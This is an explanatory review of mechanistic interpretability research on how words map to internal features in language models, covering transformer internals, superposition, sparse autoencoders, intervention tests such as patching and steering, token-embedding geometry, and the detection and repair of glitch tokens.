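# How Words and Phrases Map to Internal Features in Language Models

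## From text to features: the terms of the question

A language model is a neural network that takes text and gives every entry in a fixed vocabulary a score for how likely it is to come next. It computes these scores entirely through arithmetic on lists of numbers, called vectors. Over the past decade or so, researchers have found patterns in these vectors that correspond to things people have words for, such as the gender of a noun, Arabic script or the Golden Gate Bridge. The study of these patterns and what they do inside the network is called mechanistic interpretability. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) divides the field's usual method into three steps: taking the network apart, proposing a role for each part, and testing the proposal.

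A label like "the Golden Gate Bridge feature" is a proposal of this kind. Saying that a certain word or phrase reliably activates a certain feature is a stronger statement, though the two are easy to confuse. The stronger statement combines several claims, some of which can be true while others are false, and separating them requires some knowledge of how a model processes a word.

### One sentence through a transformer

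Nearly all current language models are transformers. Take the sentence "She rowed to the bank".

A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, units from a vocabulary that the developers fix before training, usually by merging character sequences that often occur together. Common words get their own entries, while a rarer word such as "rowed" may be split into "row" and "ed". A capital letter or a preceding space usually makes a different entry, so the same word can have three or four entries in the vocabulary. Text in other scripts is often split into smaller pieces. In the small model that Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) studied in *Towards Monosemanticity*, a single Arabic letter often takes two tokens, neither of which is a letter. Early layers have to put such pieces back together, which researchers call detokenization.

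The model then looks up each token's embedding in a table. This token embedding is a vector with hundreds of entries in a small model and up to tens of thousands in a large one. The lookup ignores context, so "bank" gets the same vector whether or not the sentence is about loans. Some models also add a vector for the token's position at this point. Models cannot reliably repeat or spell a few vocabulary entries, known as glitch tokens.

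From the embedding onward, each token position has a running vector called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives the standard description. Each layer computes an output from the stream and adds it back, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. An early layer's output stays in the stream unless a later layer adds its negative.

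Two kinds of layer alternate. Attention layers move information between positions, and each consists of several heads that work in parallel. A head does the following:

1. It multiplies the stream vector at every position by a matrix, which gives a "value" vector for each.
2. It computes a weight for each position by comparing a "query" vector from the current position with a "key" vector from the other one. The weights are positive and sum to one.
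3. It adds up the values with those weights, multiplies the sum by an output matrix and adds the result to the stream at the current position.

If an attention head at the position of "bank" puts most of its weight on "rowed", it adds something derived from "rowed" to the vector at "bank". In models that predict the next token, a head can use only the current token and earlier ones, so in "The bank was muddy", "muddy" contributes nothing to the vector at "bank". A test of how context changes a word's vector therefore has to put the context before the word.

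Feed-forward layers, or MLP layers, work on one position at a time. They multiply the stream vector by a matrix to get a list of numbers typically about four times as long, pass each number through a non-linear function, and multiply by a second matrix to return the list to the size of the stream. Each entry in the longer list is a neuron. In many current models, a neuron's value, or activation, is the product of a "gate" value and an "up" value, as Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) explain in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. The neuron adds its activation times one fixed vector to the stream, as Shone and Dunlap (2026) describe in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*.

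After the last layer, the model multiplies the stream vector by the unembedding matrix to get one score per vocabulary entry, and a softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. At the position of "bank", these are probabilities for the token that follows "bank", perhaps "and" or a full stop. According to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), the stream starts out with hardly any information beyond which token is at that position. After the last layer, it directly reveals which token the model predicts next. The vector at "bank" therefore starts out representing "bank" and ends up mostly representing some other word, which makes it awkward to label vectors by the word at their position. Elhage and Nanda's group avoided calling the stream an "embedding" partly because they believe some of its space is often reserved for information about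 other tokens.

### One word, many vectors

The usual way to compare two vectors is cosine similarity, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries, divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. Suppose the stream has only three entries, and the vector at "bank" in some middle layer is (1, 1, 0) in "She rowed to the bank" and (0.5, 0, 1) in "She wrote to the bank". The products sum to 0.5 and the lengths are about 1.41 and 1.12, so the cosine is about 0.32. Ignoring position, it was exactly 1 at the input, where "bank" has the same vector in both sentences.

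Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, measured how much a word's vector changes with context in ELMo and two transformers, BERT and GPT-2. The study compared the same word in different sentences, such as "dog" in one about a panda dog on a road and another about a dog with bacon on its back, and included only words with at least five different contexts. In all three models, the vectors of the same word grew less alike in higher layers. In GPT-2's last layer, they were hardly more alike than the vectors of two random words. The words that varied most included "the", "of" and "to", which don't have a wide range of meanings. The variety of contexts a word appears in seems to affect its vectors more than its ambiguity does, which counts against the idea that a model simply picks one of a few dictionary senses for each word.

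Raw cosines can be misleading here. In GPT-2, two random words had an average cosine of about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and nearly 1 in the last layer, because all the vectors lie in a narrow cone. In the last layer, two uses of "bank" with a cosine of 0.95 could therefore be less similar than two random words typically are. Ethayarajh corrected for this by subtracting the average for random words. After a similar correction, a single fixed direction accounted for less than 5% of the variance in a word's vectors, on average, in every layer. This figure is hard to interpret where one direction already accounts for nearly all the variance among random words, because a word's own direction can then add almost nothing and the corrected share must be small. The architecture explains why the same token gets different vectors, but how much they differ in a current model would need to be measured again.

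### Neurons, directions and superposition

If "bank" gets a different vector each time it appears, whatever stays constant about the concept of a riverbank must be some part or aspect of those vectors. The individual entries of the residual stream are poor candidates, because one could rotate the whole space, adjust the surrounding matrices to match, and get a model that behaves identically but has completely different entries. Neurons are better candidates because the non-linear function acts on each one separately, so rotating their space would generally change the model's behavior.

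But a single neuron often responded to unrelated kinds of text. One neuron in the model studied by Bricken and colleagues responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The leading explanation has been superposition, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated in small networks. On this account, a feature is a direction, and the model represents several features at once by adding their directions, each multiplied by how strongly the feature is present. A space with *d* dimensions has room for only *d* exactly perpendicular directions, but for many more that are almost perpendicular. Because these directions overlap slightly, one active feature makes others look faintly present, an effect called interference. In the toy experiment, a small network had to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them.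 When the features were usually present, it stored the two most important and dropped the rest. When they were mostly absent, it stored more than two, in directions that were not all perpendicular, and used a negative bias together with a ReLU (a function that turns negative numbers into zero) to remove the faint false readings.

The number of features a layer can store depends on how many are active at a time. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) proves bounds on this number. It models the activation vector as z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + …, where zᵢ is the strength of feature *i* and aᵢ its direction, and assumes that at most *k* of the *m* features are active in any text. If a later step has to recover each strength with a weighted sum of the vector's entries, about k² log m dimensions are enough, and nearly that many are necessary. That many are enough because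 the directions can be chosen to overlap by less than ε/k, so that *k* active features together disturb any one reading by at most ε. For fixed *k*, the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, but doubling the number active at once requires roughly four times as many dimensions. With non-linear decoding, the number of dimensions required grows only in proportion to *k*, or close to it. The proof also allows the direction used to read a feature to differ from the direction used to write it, so it may be a mistake to look for a single direction for each concept. The bounds apply to what a layer could store and don't establish what it learns to store in training.

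In 2026 several groups challenged the premise that individual neurons mix unrelated concepts. In the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argues that the field misread its classic examples, and estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main job if positive and negative activations are counted separately. Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis and warns that the figure depends on the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as one thing. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons are as sparse a set of building blocks as the learned features that had replaced them. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the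 cases they sampled.

One of their neurons adds the name "John" both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Its output is consistent even though the inputs that activate it are unrelated. The new results therefore do not quite contradict the old observation about citations and Korean, which concerned the inputs that activate a neuron. They do weaken the inference that a neuron means nothing in particular because it responds to many things.

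### Are concepts directions?

Most of this work assumes the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that neural networks represent features as directions. It goes back to word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen", and it also underlies the popular picture of prompting as navigation through a space. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong form, in which all features are directions, from a weak form, in which some are. Some models arrange the days of the week in a circle and numbers in a spiral, which are counterexamples to the strong form. The weak form has plenty of support but is almost impossible to refute, because any feature that turns out not to be a direction can be treated as an exception.

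Their remedy is to make the claim about one feature at a time, in a named model, at a named layer and on a named set of texts. Cases in the survey support this precision. GloVe, a set of word vectors from 2014, reportedly solved 75% of analogies on one test and under 30% on a larger one. A model trained on moves in the board game Othello seemed at first to have no clean linear record of the board, because a linear probe, which is a simple classifier on the activations, told black from white pieces with only 62 to 75% accuracy. When researchers probed for "mine" and "yours" instead, accuracy rose to 99%. The model did have a linear record of the board, but in categories the earlier probe had not tested. Likewise, when researchers find no feature for a word, the reason may be only that the model's categories differ from theirs.

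Lee and colleagues also distinguish between forming a representation and using it. A probe can show that information about riverbanks is available in a vector, but testing whether anything later in the network depends on that information takes a different kind of experiment.

### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

Probes need a concept to look for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that learns a whole dictionary of features without any labels. For an activation vector **x**, in the version of Bricken and colleagues, it computes

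fᵢ = ReLU(**w**ᵢ · (**x** − **b**) + cᵢ)

**x̂** = **b** + f₁**d**₁ + f₂**d**₂ + …

and training makes the following quantity small, on average over a great many activation vectors:

‖**x** − **x̂**‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The first line is the encoder. It subtracts a fixed offset **b** from the vector, measures how far the remainder points along the feature's reading weights **w**ᵢ, adds a bias cᵢ that usually acts as a threshold, and sets any negative result to zero. The result fᵢ is the feature's activation. The second line is the decoder, which rebuilds the vector by multiplying each feature's unit-length direction **d**ᵢ by its activation and adding up the results. The last expression, which training minimizes, has two competing terms. The squared error favors accurate reconstruction. The penalty, whose weight λ the researcher chooses, grows with the activations and so favors using few features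 for each vector. Bricken's group applied this method to a one-layer model with 512 neurons and trained dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 features on 8 billion activation vectors.

Suppose one feature in the "bank" example has reading weights (0.6, 0.8, 0) and bias −0.5, leaving out the offset. On the vector from "She rowed to the bank", it gives 0.6 + 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.9. On the vector from "She wrote to the bank", it gives 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2, which ReLU turns into 0. The feature is therefore on in the first sentence and off in the second, even though the word is the same.

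If the feature's decoder direction is also (0.6, 0.8, 0), it contributes (0.54, 0.72, 0) to the reconstruction of (1, 1, 0). The squared error drops from 2 to 0.29, while the penalty adds 0.9λ to the loss. Activating the feature therefore lowers the total loss as long as λ is below 1.9. With a larger λ, the loss would be lower with that activation at zero, and the "riverbank" reading would disappear without any change in the language model. The threshold matters just as much. If the bias rises from −0.5 to −0.2, the feature gives 1.2 on the rowing sentence and 0.1 on the writing sentence, so "bank" now activates it in both.

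Unlike a neuron, an SAE feature is part of a second network that approximates the model. That network's training objective does not involve the model's output, so, as Bricken's group point out, a feature could in theory capture a regularity of the text that the model doesn't use.

### What "reliably activates" can mean

Suppose someone labels the toy feature "riverbank" and says that the word "bank" reliably activates it. There are at least four claims in the neighbourhood:

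1. Sensitivity: the feature activates on all, or nearly all, texts about riverbanks.
2. Specificity: it stays silent on texts about anything else.
3. Lexical sufficiency: the word "bank" is enough to activate it, whatever the surrounding text. A word with this power is a lexical trigger.
4. Effect: the feature's activity changes what the model goes on to output.

The two toy sentences refute lexical sufficiency but are compatible with perfect specificity. For an ambiguous word, sufficiency and specificity exclude each other, because a feature that every "bank" activates will also activate on letters to lenders. Sensitivity is still untested, since neither sentence uses an alternative such as "shore" or "the water's edge". A researcher who had seen only rowing sentences might well have called this the "bank" feature and wrongly believed that the word alone was enough to activate it.

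That mistake is natural because people usually label features by reading the passages that activate them most. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, note that these passages show what a feature does but not what it fails to do. They define sensitivity as the probability that a feature activates on texts similar to its activating examples. If a feature for harmful requests responded to only an arbitrary subset of them, its top examples would not reveal the gap.

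Bricken and colleagues tested sensitivity, specificity and effect separately for a feature that responds to Arabic script. Specificity was high. Arabic made up only 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active. That share was 25% when the feature was barely active and 98% at activations above 5. Sensitivity was less consistent. In five randomly drawn examples, the feature missed the prefix "al-", the Arabic counterpart of "the", but another feature for Arabic script was active there. The dictionary as a whole still registered the script, so a gap in one feature doesn't necessarily mean a gap in the model. Their summary figure, a correlation of 0.74 between the feature and an automatic score for Arabic script, combines sensitivity and specificity, so it doesn't show which of them fell short. The group cared more about specificity because they wanted to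 rule out features that mix unrelated things, but misses matter as much as false alarms to someone who wants to know whether a given word will activate a feature.

### Testing whether a feature does anything

The first three claims can be checked from a record of when a feature is active alone, but checking the claim of effect requires an intervention. Three kinds of intervention are common.

Ablation means removing part of a model's internal activity and observing what changes. Researchers can set an activation to zero or to its average over many texts. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, find the average slightly more principled because zero has no special meaning for most activations. When Bricken's group removed the Arabic feature's contribution, the model gave lower probability to the Arabic tokens that followed and higher probability to punctuation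 that Arabic shares with other scripts.

Activation patching copies an internal value from one run into another. To find where a model processes the landmark in "The Colosseum is in", one saves the activations from "The Louvre is in", copies them into the Colosseum run one component at a time, and checks whether "Paris" becomes more likely relative to "Rome". This is more controlled than ablation because both prompts are English statements about a landmark's location, so the patch tests only what differs between them. For "bank", one could copy the vector at that position from the rowing sentence into the writing sentence, but this would carry over every difference the two verbs made to the vector. To test the toy feature alone, one would raise its activation from 0 to 0.9 and leave the rest of the vector unchanged.

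Patching can test whether a component is sufficient or necessary, depending on the direction of copying. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with a made-up circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron responds to the combination. Pasting pieces of the correct run into a run on random words tests which pieces are sufficient, and only the neuron's output restores "Prize" by itself. Pasting pieces of the random run into the correct one tests which are necessary, and replacing the head, the neuron or either word embedding breaks the answer. Published claims sometimes conflate the two. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) objects to inferring "this component is the mechanism" from "patching this component changes the behaviour", since other routes may produce the same behaviour. Tests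 of necessity can also make a feature look unimportant, because a backup sometimes takes over when a component is ablated. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case in which the backup compensated for about 70% of the lost effect.

In steering, researchers add a chosen vector to the activations, or hold a feature at a high value, and examine the output. Bricken's group gave their model the numbers from one to ten, fixed the Arabic feature at its highest observed value, and got continuations that fit the label. Such results are vivid but limited evidence. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) notes, among other practical obstacles, that directions can drift between layers and languages, and that different features' directions are rarely quite perpendicular, so a push along one moves others as well. A feature that changes the output a good deal at its maximum may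 do very little at the strength it reaches when the model reads "bank" in ordinary text.

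## The table of token vectors and its defective entries

The table of token embeddings is the easiest place to collect evidence about how words map to internal states, since anyone with a copy of the weights can study it without running the model. The earliest work of this kind looked for meaning in the distances and directions between vectors. More recent work has searched whole vocabularies and found thousands of entries that models can't handle properly.

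### Word arithmetic

The best-known finding about such tables is older than the transformer. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues at Google released word2vec, a small network that learns one vector per word by predicting which words occur near one another. Its vectors seemed to solve analogies by arithmetic. To complete "man is to king as woman is to ...", one computes

**v** = **king** − **man** + **woman**

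entry by entry, and then searches the vocabulary for the word whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to **v**. The answer was "queen".

The usual code leaves the three input words out of that search, and the result depends on this. Suppose the vectors have two entries, with "man" at (1, 2), "woman" at (1, 1), "king" at (4, 1) and "queen" at (4, −2). Then **v** is (4, 0). Its cosine with "king" is 0.97 and its cosine with "queen" is 0.89, so the search returns "queen" only because "king" is excluded. The step from "man" to "woman" has the same direction as the step from "king" to "queen" but is a third as long.

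Real vectors often behave the same way. In 2016 Tal Linzen showed, in *Issues in Evaluating Semantic Spaces Using Word Analogies*, that the search mostly returns one of the input words unless they are excluded. For some kinds of analogy, taking the nearest neighbor of the word in the place of "king", with no arithmetic, did surprisingly well. The exclusion can also distort studies of bias. Malvina Nissim and colleagues pointed out in 2020, in *Fair Is Better than Sensational*, that the standard code cannot return "doctor" for "man is to doctor as woman is to ...", however close its vector is. The offsets between words carry some information, since the arithmetic beats the nearest-neighbor shortcut on many kinds of analogy, but the famous equation means only that "queen" is the closest word to the result apart from "king".

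The result may also not carry over to language models. A word2vec vector is the method's final output, whereas a token embedding is the input to dozens of layers. Many entries in a language model's table are also fragments such as "ed", which don't fit into analogies of this kind.

### Testing for a smooth surface

Much theoretical work on language models assumes that the token vectors lie on or near a manifold, a smooth surface that may curve but looks flat up close. Each connected piece of a manifold has the same number of dimensions throughout. In *Token Embeddings Violate the Manifold Hypothesis*, Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025) framed this assumption as a null hypothesis that data could reject.

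The test counts a token's neighbors within a growing radius. If points are evenly spread, doubling the radius doubles the count on a line, quadruples it on a flat sheet, and multiplies it by 2ⁿ in *n* dimensions. A plot of the logarithm of the count against the logarithm of the radius is then a straight line with slope *n*. If the slope changes abruptly at some radius, the neighborhood is not a flat patch of a single dimension. The test looks for such a change around every token, at a significance level of 0.001.

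The second null hypothesis, that the token vectors lie on a "fiber bundle", is more permissive. A fiber bundle has a two-scale structure around every point, like that of a long strip of paper. On the strip, the count grows with the square of the radius until the circle is as wide as the strip. After that, only the strip's length adds points, so the slope drops from 2 to 1. Robinson and colleagues prove that the slope around a point in a fiber bundle can only fall as the radius grows, so a significant rise rules out both the fiber bundle and the manifold. The slope would rise, for example, at a point on a thread glued to a sheet, because the count grows slowly until the circle reaches the sheet.

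They ran the tests on four open models:

| Model | Tokens | Manifold rejected at | Fiber bundle rejected at | Median dimension, smaller radii | Median dimension, larger radii |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 68 tokens | 19 tokens | 389 | 14 |
| Llemma-7B | 32,016 | 33 tokens | 1 token | 4,096 | 11 |
| Mistral-7B | 32,016 | 40 tokens | 3 tokens | 48 | 6 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 50,254 | 54 tokens | none | 108 | 5 |

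The test rejects the manifold hypothesis at only 0.10% to 0.14% of the tokens in each model, although the abstract calls rejections frequent. A threshold of one in a thousand would produce close to that many rejections even if every neighborhood were smooth, or about 50 tokens each in GPT-2 and Pythia and 32 in each of the other two models. The paper says its p-values account for multiple testing. If that correction covers the whole vocabulary, chance would produce almost no rejections, but if it covers only the several tests on each token, most of the listed tokens could be false alarms. The strongest cases hold up either way, because the smallest p-value in each model stays below 0.01 even when multiplied by the number of tokens, which is a strict correction. A manifold has to be smooth everywhere, so one solid exception is enough to reject the hypothesis for the whole table, but it is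 weak evidence about the typical token.

A rejection is also ambiguous, because the neighborhood may contain a true kink or may only bend more sharply than the test allows. A smooth surface can pass through any finite set of points if it is crumpled enough, so a useful test has to limit how sharply the surface may bend. Robinson and colleagues set that limit by inspecting the plots for a random sample of tokens.

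They stress that failing to reject smoothness for a token doesn't establish it, so the remaining 99.9% of tokens can't be counted as smooth. The plot for "#" in GPT-2 shows no change of slope and gives a dimension of about 53, but there could still be a kink too slight to detect from the nearby tokens. The plot for "$" has two visible changes of slope, at radii of 3.8 and 4.0, but its p-value doesn't reach the threshold for rejection.

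A second argument in the paper, which does not depend on these counts, is that the estimated dimension varies too much from token to token for the tokens to lie on a single connected surface. At smaller radii, a quarter of GPT-2's tokens have an estimated dimension of 20 or less, and another quarter have one of 531 or more. Robinson, Dey and Sweet (2024), in *The structure of the token space for large language models*, had already found a median of 15.8 for GPT-2 tokens that contain a digit and 498 for the others. The estimates themselves are less reliable, since they depend heavily on the radius. Changing the radius lowers Llemma's median from 4,096, the size of the whole space, to 11.

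The 2025 paper partly attributes the irregular tokens to ambiguity, noting that "affect", "monitor" and "wins" on the GPT-2 list can each play more than one grammatical role. This is weak evidence, because ambiguous words are very common in English and the short list also includes "laughable", "nuance" and "Malaysian". According to the paper, Llemma and Mistral have identical sets of tokens, yet no word appears on both of their lists. If the irregularities came from the language, the lists would be expected to overlap somewhat. Robinson and colleagues conclude that each model's training produces its own irregularities, though noise in the test would produce the same mismatch.

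The paper also predicts, on mathematical grounds, that prompts with irregular tokens will get less stable responses. If the set of single tokens isn't a manifold, then sequences of *w* − 1 tokens and sequences of *w* tokens cannot both form manifolds, so lengthening the context never permanently removes the irregularities. A second theorem gives conditions under which they persist in the output of a "generic" transformer, roughly one without special coincidences in its weights. Mistral and Pythia meet these conditions when the dimensions are measured at smaller radii, but GPT-2 and Llemma do not. Nobody has shown that trained transformers are generic in this sense, and the paper leaves testing the prediction on actual responses to future work.

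### A smooth surface in later layers?

Mabrok (2026), in *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models*, accepts that the input table is irregular and proposes that the model's processing creates a smooth surface, on which the residual stream vectors lie from the first layer onward. In this account, each token has a region of the surface where it would get the highest score as the next token. Generating text means reducing a point on this continuous surface to the token whose region contains it.

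Mabrok ran Wikipedia passages through six models from the GPT-2, OPT and Pythia families, with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters, and collected about 1,800 vectors per layer. He estimated the dimension of each layer's vectors from the ratio between the distances to a vector's second-nearest and nearest neighbors. In a space of many dimensions, most neighbors are about equally far away, so ratios close to 1 indicate a high dimension. In all six models, the estimate rose toward the middle layers, peaked between 19 and 22, and then fell, although the vectors in the stream had 768 to 2,048 entries. Estimates of local curvature were low in every layer.

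These measurements are compatible with a smooth surface, but none of them could have ruled one out. The estimator returns a number for any cloud of points, even one made of lines joined to sheets, which is not a smooth surface. Mabrok also derives a prediction about the margin, the gap between the scores of the two most likely next tokens. For small values of ε, the share of the surface where the margin is below ε should grow in proportion to ε. This would appear as a slope of 1 on a logarithmic plot, and the slopes for the six models were between 0.87 and 1.12. The agreement is weak support, because almost any quantity spread fairly evenly just above zero would give a slope near 1, with or without a manifold.

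Mabrok lists several ways in which the idea may fail. The vectors may lie near a surface without lying on it, and different languages may occupy disconnected pieces. The surface may also have a fold or a cusp where context settles the meaning of an ambiguous word such as "bank", and these words are where a continuous map of meaning would be most useful. One suggested check is whether the estimated dimension changes with the size of the neighborhood, which is essentially what Robinson and colleagues tested for the input table. The two papers don't contradict each other so far, because Robinson and colleagues studied a fixed list of vectors, while Mabrok's idea concerns the states that a model computes from whole passages. Applying the test to the later layers of the same models could show whether the papers conflict.

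### Glitch tokens

Some entries in the table are plainly defective. In *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) reported a set of strings that GPT-2 and GPT-3 failed to repeat when asked. The most famous is " SolidGoldMagikarp", which is a single token including the space at its start. The models failed in strange ways, sometimes responding with insults. Many of the strings also made GPT-3 give varying answers at a setting that should always produce the same one.

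The follow-up post *SolidGoldMagikarp II* (2023) recounts that Rumbelow and Watkins discovered the defective entries while sorting the table's token vectors into clusters. Most of the clusters made sense, but the same odd strings kept turning up next to the clusters' centers. These strings turned out to lie closest to the center of the entire set of 50,257 vectors. A commenter on *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* then found several of them, including "TheNitromeFan" and "Smartstocks", in a list of usernames.

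That origin points to the explanation most researchers now accept. Developers build the vocabulary from one collection of text and often train the model on another. A username that appears thousands of times in the first collection gets its own entry. If it hardly ever appears in the second, training almost never adjusts its input vector, which stays close to its small random starting values. The later layers then receive a vector they have not been trained to use.

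Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, used this explanation to find such tokens from a model's weights. Some vocabulary entries cannot occur in ordinary text, so their vectors serve as examples of untrained entries in that model. Land and Bartolo ranked the other tokens by how closely their vectors resembled these, or by how short the vectors were, depending on the architecture. They then tested the most suspicious candidates by prompting the model to repeat them. Typically, 0.1% to 1% of the vocabulary turned out to be under-trained. They confirmed " SolidGoldMagikarp" as a glitch token in GPT-J and Phi-2 but not in GPT-2, although all three inherited the entry from the same vocabulary. Whether an entry is defective therefore depends on the training text as well as the vocabulary.

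*Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (Miyashita, 2026) analyzed the unembedding matrix on the output side of the model, which in many models is the same table as the input embeddings. The paper used singular value decomposition, which rewrites the matrix as a list of directions ranked by weight. Each direction assigns a number to every token, and when the model's final vector points along a direction, the scores of the tokens with the highest numbers rise most. Miyashita examined the top 20 tokens for each of the first 30 directions in three models. In GPT-OSS-120B, the leading direction favored punctuation and words such as "and" and "the". In Gemma-2-2B, two of the leading directions favored English words printed with the long s, which went out of use around 1800. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, several directions favored Korean characters.

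Some of these groups are much tighter than others. The top 20 tokens of the best Gemma direction had an average cosine similarity of 0.88 with one another, while the average was 0.10 for a GPT-OSS direction that Miyashita labels as attribute and category nouns ("Colours", "Ages", "Batteries"). The labels come from reading the top tokens, as feature labels usually do, and have the same weakness. The sign of each direction is also arbitrary, so a list of the highest-scoring tokens covers only one of its two ends.

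The same decomposition yields a score for spotting glitch tokens. For each token, Miyashita multiplies the absolute value of its number on each direction by that direction's weight, then adds up the results. The total is closely related to the length of the token's vector, and a low total marks the token as suspect. In GPT-OSS-120B, the score flagged 9,819 tokens, or 4.88% of the vocabulary, including Chinese gambling spam and a string about a plant encyclopedia that users had already reported as a glitch token. But reserved entries with no text had the lowest scores, and in Gemma the lowest-scoring tokens were mostly single letters and control characters. Miyashita has not yet compared the score with labelled lists of glitch tokens, so its error rate is unknown.

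### Testing every entry

*GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives the most thorough count of glitch tokens so far. It tests ten open models on every entry in their vocabularies, asking each model to repeat the string, spell it character by character, and count its characters. It counts an entry as a glitch token if the model fails any of the three tasks. By this definition, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has 22,026 glitch tokens, or 17.17% of its vocabulary, and Qwen3.8-27B has 29,451, or 11.86%. The average over the ten models is 14.88%.

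These rates are far above the 0.1% to 1% of Land and Bartolo, and part of the difference is due to the tasks. A model receives "bank" as one unit and never sees its letters, so it may use a word perfectly well and still miscount its characters. Tang and colleagues re-scored their results under narrower definitions:

| Entry counts as a glitch token if the model fails at | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Qwen3.8-27B |
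|---|---|---|
| repeating | 11,733 (9.1%) | 16,884 (6.8%) |
| repeating or spelling | 16,579 (12.9%) | 23,706 (9.5%) |
| repeating, spelling or counting | 22,026 (17.2%) | 29,451 (11.9%) |

The length task alone accounts for about a quarter of the Llama failures, a fifth of the Qwen failures, and 15% to 29% of the failures in the other models. Tang and colleagues argue that counting failures are mostly specific to particular tokens, because at least 80% of each vocabulary passes the task. Their argument would be more convincing if they broke the results down by length, since short strings are easier to count. The same objection applies to spelling, so repetition is the fairest measure of whether an entry works.

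Even on repetition alone, Tang and colleagues' rates are many times higher than Land and Bartolo's. Land and Bartolo looked for barely trained entries, and they prompted the model only with candidates that already looked suspicious in the weights. Tang and colleagues tested every entry and required an exact match, so an answer that was wrong by one byte counted as a failure. Their figure is best read as the share of entries that a model doesn't handle precisely, and untrained entries are probably a small part of that share.

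Defective entries probably affect a much smaller share of ordinary text than of the vocabulary. Some of the shorter tokens that a tokenizer merges into longer ones stay in the vocabulary when they are no longer needed. One of Qwen's glitch tokens is "rastructure", a step on the way to "Infrastructure". In normal writing the tokenizer nearly always merges this fragment into the full word, so it rarely reaches the model, which would also explain why the model never learned to use it. Miyashita cites an estimate that such leftovers make up about 10% of the tokens in major tokenizers.

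Other glitch tokens do turn up in practice, particularly in code and product names. Tang and colleagues give the example of "fortawesome", which is one token, while "fort awesome" is made of normal tokens. The model described a library of icons when asked about "fort awesome", but a game about building forts when asked about "fortawesome".

### The same text as other tokens

A string can be split into tokens in many ways, so one can change the split without changing the text or the model. The simplest way is to delete the merge rule that creates a glitch token. Tang and colleagues found that this repaired 37% of the glitch tokens in Llama-3.1-8B and 41% in Qwen3.8-27B, but broke so many normal tokens that the overall glitch rate rose in both models. For example, the tokenizer needs "rastructure" to build "Infrastructure", so without it "Infrastructure" is split into three pieces and fails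 the tests.

GlitchPatch therefore replaces a glitch token only where it appears in a prompt, which by design leaves normal tokens unaffected. For each glitch token, it lists the sequences of normal tokens that spell exactly the same bytes, ranks them with a quick score and tests up to eight. It keeps the best one if it passes a further set of prompts. This repaired an average of 85.10% of the glitch tokens across the ten models.

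The repair rate depends a good deal on the choice of pieces. Tang and colleagues tried splitting every glitch token into single characters or bytes in three models, and this repaired at most 54% of them, whereas GlitchPatch repaired 85% to 89% in the same models. A model can evidently rebuild a string from some sets of pieces but not from others, which raises the question of how early layers combine them.

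Part of the improvement may have little to do with bad vectors, because smaller pieces reveal more of a word's spelling and should make any word easier to spell and count. But GlitchPatch also repaired 82% of the tokens that the model had failed to repeat, and it helped with more practical tasks. On a sample of glitch tokens from five models, accuracy rose from 43.7% to 69.3% on questions about the thing a string names, and from 39.5% to 65.7% on copying a passage exactly. The loss on the 32 tokens after a glitch token also fell by 3.8%, which suggests that a bad entry makes later text slightly harder for the model to predict.

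An older repair method, which Tang and colleagues used for comparison, tests the table more directly. It leaves the tokenization unchanged and mixes the glitch token's vector with the vectors of nearby normal tokens. This repaired 58% of the glitch tokens on average. Together, the two repairs are good evidence that in most of these failures the fault lies in the token's vector and the rest of the network can process the string.

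That conclusion required running the model, because the table only determines the starting point. The lookup ignores context, so measuring the entry for "bank" cannot reveal which sense a later layer represents or which features become active there. Even the number of defective entries depends on more than the vocabulary. Llama-3.1-70B has the same 128,256 tokens as the 8B model but fails on 15,878 of them, about 6,000 fewer than the 8B model. The lower count could mean that the larger model learned better vectors or that its layers handle bad ones better.

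## How word pieces are combined into words and phrases

Tokenizers often split words in places that have nothing to do with their meaning. The Llama-2-7B tokenizer splits "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern", and it uses two tokens for "Hawaii" but four for "hawaii". Models can usually still process such words because they combine the pieces internally, which is called detokenization. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) introduced the term in *Softmax Linear Units* after finding neurons in early layers that activated on the last piece of split words such as "Libertarian", and on the last token of famous names and compound words.

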